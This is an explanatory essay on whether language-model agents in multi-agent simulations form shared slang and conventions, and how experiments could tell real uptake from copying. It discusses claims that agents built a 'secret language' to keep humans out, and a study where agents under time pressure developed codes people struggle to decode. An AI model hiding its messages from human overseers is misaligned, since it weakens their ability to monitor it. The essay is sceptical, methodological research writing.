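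This weakens the explanation that agents agree only because they share a prior. If the model's preferences had fixed the labels, agents from separate populations would have matched about as often as agents from the same one. The prior still seems to have affected which kinds of words the agents considered, since nothing in the objects suggested colors.

The result doesn't rule out copying, because agents that only repeated words from their recent games would also agree within a population and differ between populations. The experiment shows that the agreement came from interaction, but not why an agent repeated a word.

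In a smaller study, *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents invented words for five unfamiliar visual objects. They began with many competing words and, after 200 rounds, shared one word for each object. Two agents had no successful interaction until round 35. The study followed only one population, so it can't show whether another would have chosen different words.

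### "The ledger remembers"

The best-known examples of agents' slang come from Emergence World, a simulation developed by the New York company Emergence AI. *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes it as a laboratory for studying agents that act on their own for long periods. Agents move between dozens of locations, hold roles, build up memories, earn and spend a currency, and vote on their town's constitution. The second report on the simulation, from September 2026, covers eight worlds of ten agents each. The worlds ran for 16 days with New York's weather and more than 120 tools, according to TIC's en la Web's *Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026).

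Price and colleagues' eight towns also had ten agents each and are probably the same worlds. If so, the two reports are not independent evidence.

One phrase that spread was "the ledger remembers". SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) explains it as a warning that the town records what agents do and will judge them by that record. It reports more than 5,000 uses, while TIC's en la Web reports almost 5,000 for the variant "ledger remembers who". For ten agents over 16 days, 5,000 uses would be about 31 per agent per day.

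Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes expressions that one agent introduced and others adopted. Before long, the agents used them without explanation. Some expressions became patterns for making new ones. Nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

The linguist Tony Thorne, who runs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read the transcripts and compared them to *Finnegans Wake* and Flann O'Brien. He found a mixture of poetic language, technical language and ordinary metaphor. Downes (2026) adds in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* that agents used less slang and jargon in worlds that mixed different models. This suggests that a shared prior encouraged slang and jargon, perhaps because copies of one model tend to produce the same metaphors.

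Emergence ran each world only once, so it isn't known whether "the ledger remembers" would appear again in a new run with the same model. If it usually did, the phrase would come more from the model than from the town's history.

### Shorthand or secret language?

Some news coverage made much stronger claims. Euronews called the slang a secret language in the headline of *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). According to the headline of Fernández de Lis (2026), *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the agents had invented a language to keep humans out.

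The share of messages that observers couldn't understand reached about 55% in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world, and more than 40% in the Claude world. It was around 20% in the DeepSeek world and below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. SmarterArticles attributes the most famous phrase, "the ledger remembers", to agents running on a Mistral model, so it seems to come from a world where observers understood nearly all messages.

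A message can also be baffling only because the reader lacks one definition. An agent running on an Anthropic model wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The grammar and most of the words are plain English, but the reader needs to know that "cold hands" are independent reviewers. The phrase then presumably means that three reviews improved the paper. Baronchelli notes that other messages used technical jargon with no clear referent, and a glossary wouldn't help with those.

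Nobody has shown that agents have invented an entirely new language or are deliberately concealing what they mean, as Baronchelli also points out. To test for concealment, an experimenter could tell some agents that people will read their messages and tell others that nobody will. If agents use shorthand only to save effort, it should be about equally obscure in both groups, or clearer in the group that expects human readers. Agents trying to keep people from understanding them would write more obscurely when they expected people to read their messages.

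Agents can develop much less readable codes when they have a reason to. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents worked on a task over several rounds with a time budget of either 2,000 or 150 seconds, and some groups had a review stage between rounds. Agents with 2,000 seconds had no need to depart from English. When the budget was 150 seconds, groups without a review stage generally failed. Most runs with a review stage also failed, but in the successful runs agents developed systematic codes that, according to the study, most people would struggle to decode.

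*GlossoGen* measures how far messages depart from English by how poorly GPT-2, an older language model, predicts them. This measure works for compressed codes but could miss English words that agents use with their own local meanings. For example, a message that calls a featureless object "red" is ordinary English, but an outsider can't tell which object it refers to.

### When copying looks like uptake

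A language model tends to continue the text it is given, so an agent may repeat a new word just because the word is in its context. De Marzo and colleagues found that this explains most of the shared wording on the wiki. Their model gives the probability that an agent writes form A of a word when a share ρ of the uses it can see have that form:

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ

Here μ_A is the probability that an agent writes A when only the rival form B is visible, and μ_B is the probability that it writes B when only A is visible. For names coined on the wiki, μ_A + μ_B averages 0.09. If the two are equal and 80% of the visible uses are "#4", the next agent writes "#4" with probability 0.045 + 0.91 × 0.8 ≈ 0.77.

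If an agent is trying to match its readers and expects them to use whatever most of the page uses, it should instead write "#4" almost every time. In the wiki data, the probability of using a coined name rose almost in proportion to its share of the page, with a slope of 0.94. This fits agents that each copy one visible example at random better than agents that identify and follow the majority.

A convention can still begin with copying. People learn many conventions by imitation, and the wiki's shared wording made notes easier for new agents to read. But counting adopters doesn't show whether they understand a word or are only repeating it.

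Words can also spread through a population of agents without acquiring stable meanings, according to Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*. They report that more than 521 agents on Moltbook used "crustafarian", a term for followers of the site's lobster-themed religion. They also measured how much the contexts of words in general changed from week to week. The average change was 0.226 on Moltbook and 0.120 on Reddit, on a scale where 0 means no change.

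These averages cover thousands of words, most of them ordinary English, so they don't show whether "crustafarian" changed its meaning. Moltbook's score was also high after the researchers shuffled the text between weeks, so part of it reflects varied usage rather than change over time.

Lin and colleagues argue that Moltbook's newness doesn't explain the difference either. They cite the correlation between how far a word shifts in one week and how far it shifts in the next, which was statistically significant in the first eight weeks of a new Reddit forum but not on Moltbook. But the correlation was smaller on the new forum (0.082) than on Moltbook (about 0.17), so the comparison doesn't show that the new human forum had developed more stable meanings.

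### What vocabulary statistics can establish

Statistics on repetition are even further from showing uptake. Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, had eight small open models talk in pairs for ten turns, producing 5,760 dialogs. A one-line prompt told them to solve a puzzle together, to outwit an opponent in a negotiation, or just to chat. The researchers scored the dialogs with a formula that multiplies three terms:

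CORE = [H(C) / log K_max] × (1 − r)^α × (1 − s)^β

H(C) is the entropy of the types of conversation that occur, K_max is the largest number of types considered, r is the share of word sequences that occur more than once, and s is the average similarity between consecutive messages. A high score means varied conversation.

The exponents come from two regularities in language. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency falls with its rank as 1/rank^α, so a higher α means that a few words dominate. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words grows with a text's length n as n^β, so a higher β means that new words keep appearing.

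| Prompt | CORE | Zipf exponent (α) | Heaps exponent (β) | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.163 | 2.03 | 0.604 | 1,059 |
| Competitive | 0.155 | 1.97 | 0.600 | 1,163 |
| Neutral | 0.247 | 1.90 | 0.637 | 1,699 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that cooperation increases both repetition and vocabulary growth. Their table supports only the claim about repetition. Neutral conversations had the highest Heaps exponent, a measure of vocabulary growth, and cooperative ones used the fewest different words. The difference of 0.004 between the cooperative and competitive exponents could easily be due to chance, because the exponents varied by about 0.10 between pairs of models.

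The clearest result is that casual conversation was more varied than the puzzle or the negotiation. Even this may come from the subject matter, since the three tasks call for different words. The agents also had no payoffs, so the study tests how models talk when a prompt mentions cooperation, which may differ from how they talk when they need to cooperate.

CORE can flag conversations that have become repetitive, but it can't show that one agent adopted another's word. The formula doesn't track who is speaking, so one agent repeating itself can get the same score as two agents that share a vocabulary. A better count would include only words that one agent introduced and the other later used. For comparison, the experimenter could pair messages from agents in different dialogs on the same subject, to see how many words would match anyway.

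### Stronger evidence that a word is shared

One test is whether agents still use a word after its coiner has left. On Moltbook, about half of the widely adopted names from the first two weeks reappeared in April or later, according to Baronchelli. But a word can stay in use without any agent remembering it, because agents can read it in old text. On the wiki, agents were typically active for about two hours and kept no memories, while their pages typically stayed up for about 15 days. To test whether agents remember a word, an experimenter would have to remove the coiner, hide every message that contains the word, and then give the remaining agents an occasion to use it.

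Agents that understand a word should also apply it correctly to new cases. In one town, "clean null" meant a claim that had been properly tested and showed no effect, and an agent later made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. The experimenter could show the agents new results, some from good tests and some from bad ones, and see whether they use the term only for good tests that found no effect. A fresh copy of the model should do the same task, because anyone who knows statistics might guess the meaning. Only the agents' advantage over the fresh copy would be due to their time in the town.

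*Lexical Consensus* (2026) sets a similar standard. The link between a new word and the thing it names should be stable and shared, and an agent should be able both to produce the word for the thing and to pick out the thing from the word.

The most direct test is to swap the word and see whether the receiver acts differently. Suppose an agent reads "send this to cold hands" and asks an independent reviewer to check its work. The experimenter restores the agent to its earlier state and changes the message. If the agent understands the phrase to mean independent reviewers, "send this to independent reviewers" should lead to the same action, while "send this to warm hands" should not. If a fresh copy of the model, with no history in the town, also finds a reviewer after reading "cold hands", then agents can understand the phrase without having learned it there.

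The same method would show whether "the ledger remembers" affects what agents do. If agents repay their debts equally often whether or not a reminder includes the phrase, it may have had little effect in its thousands of uses.

An agent could pass all these tests without expecting anyone else to know the word, but Lewis's definition of convention requires that expectation. Adding a newcomer to the town would help to test for it. If agents explain "cold hands" to the newcomer but use it without explanation among themselves, they are distinguishing those who share the convention from those who don't.
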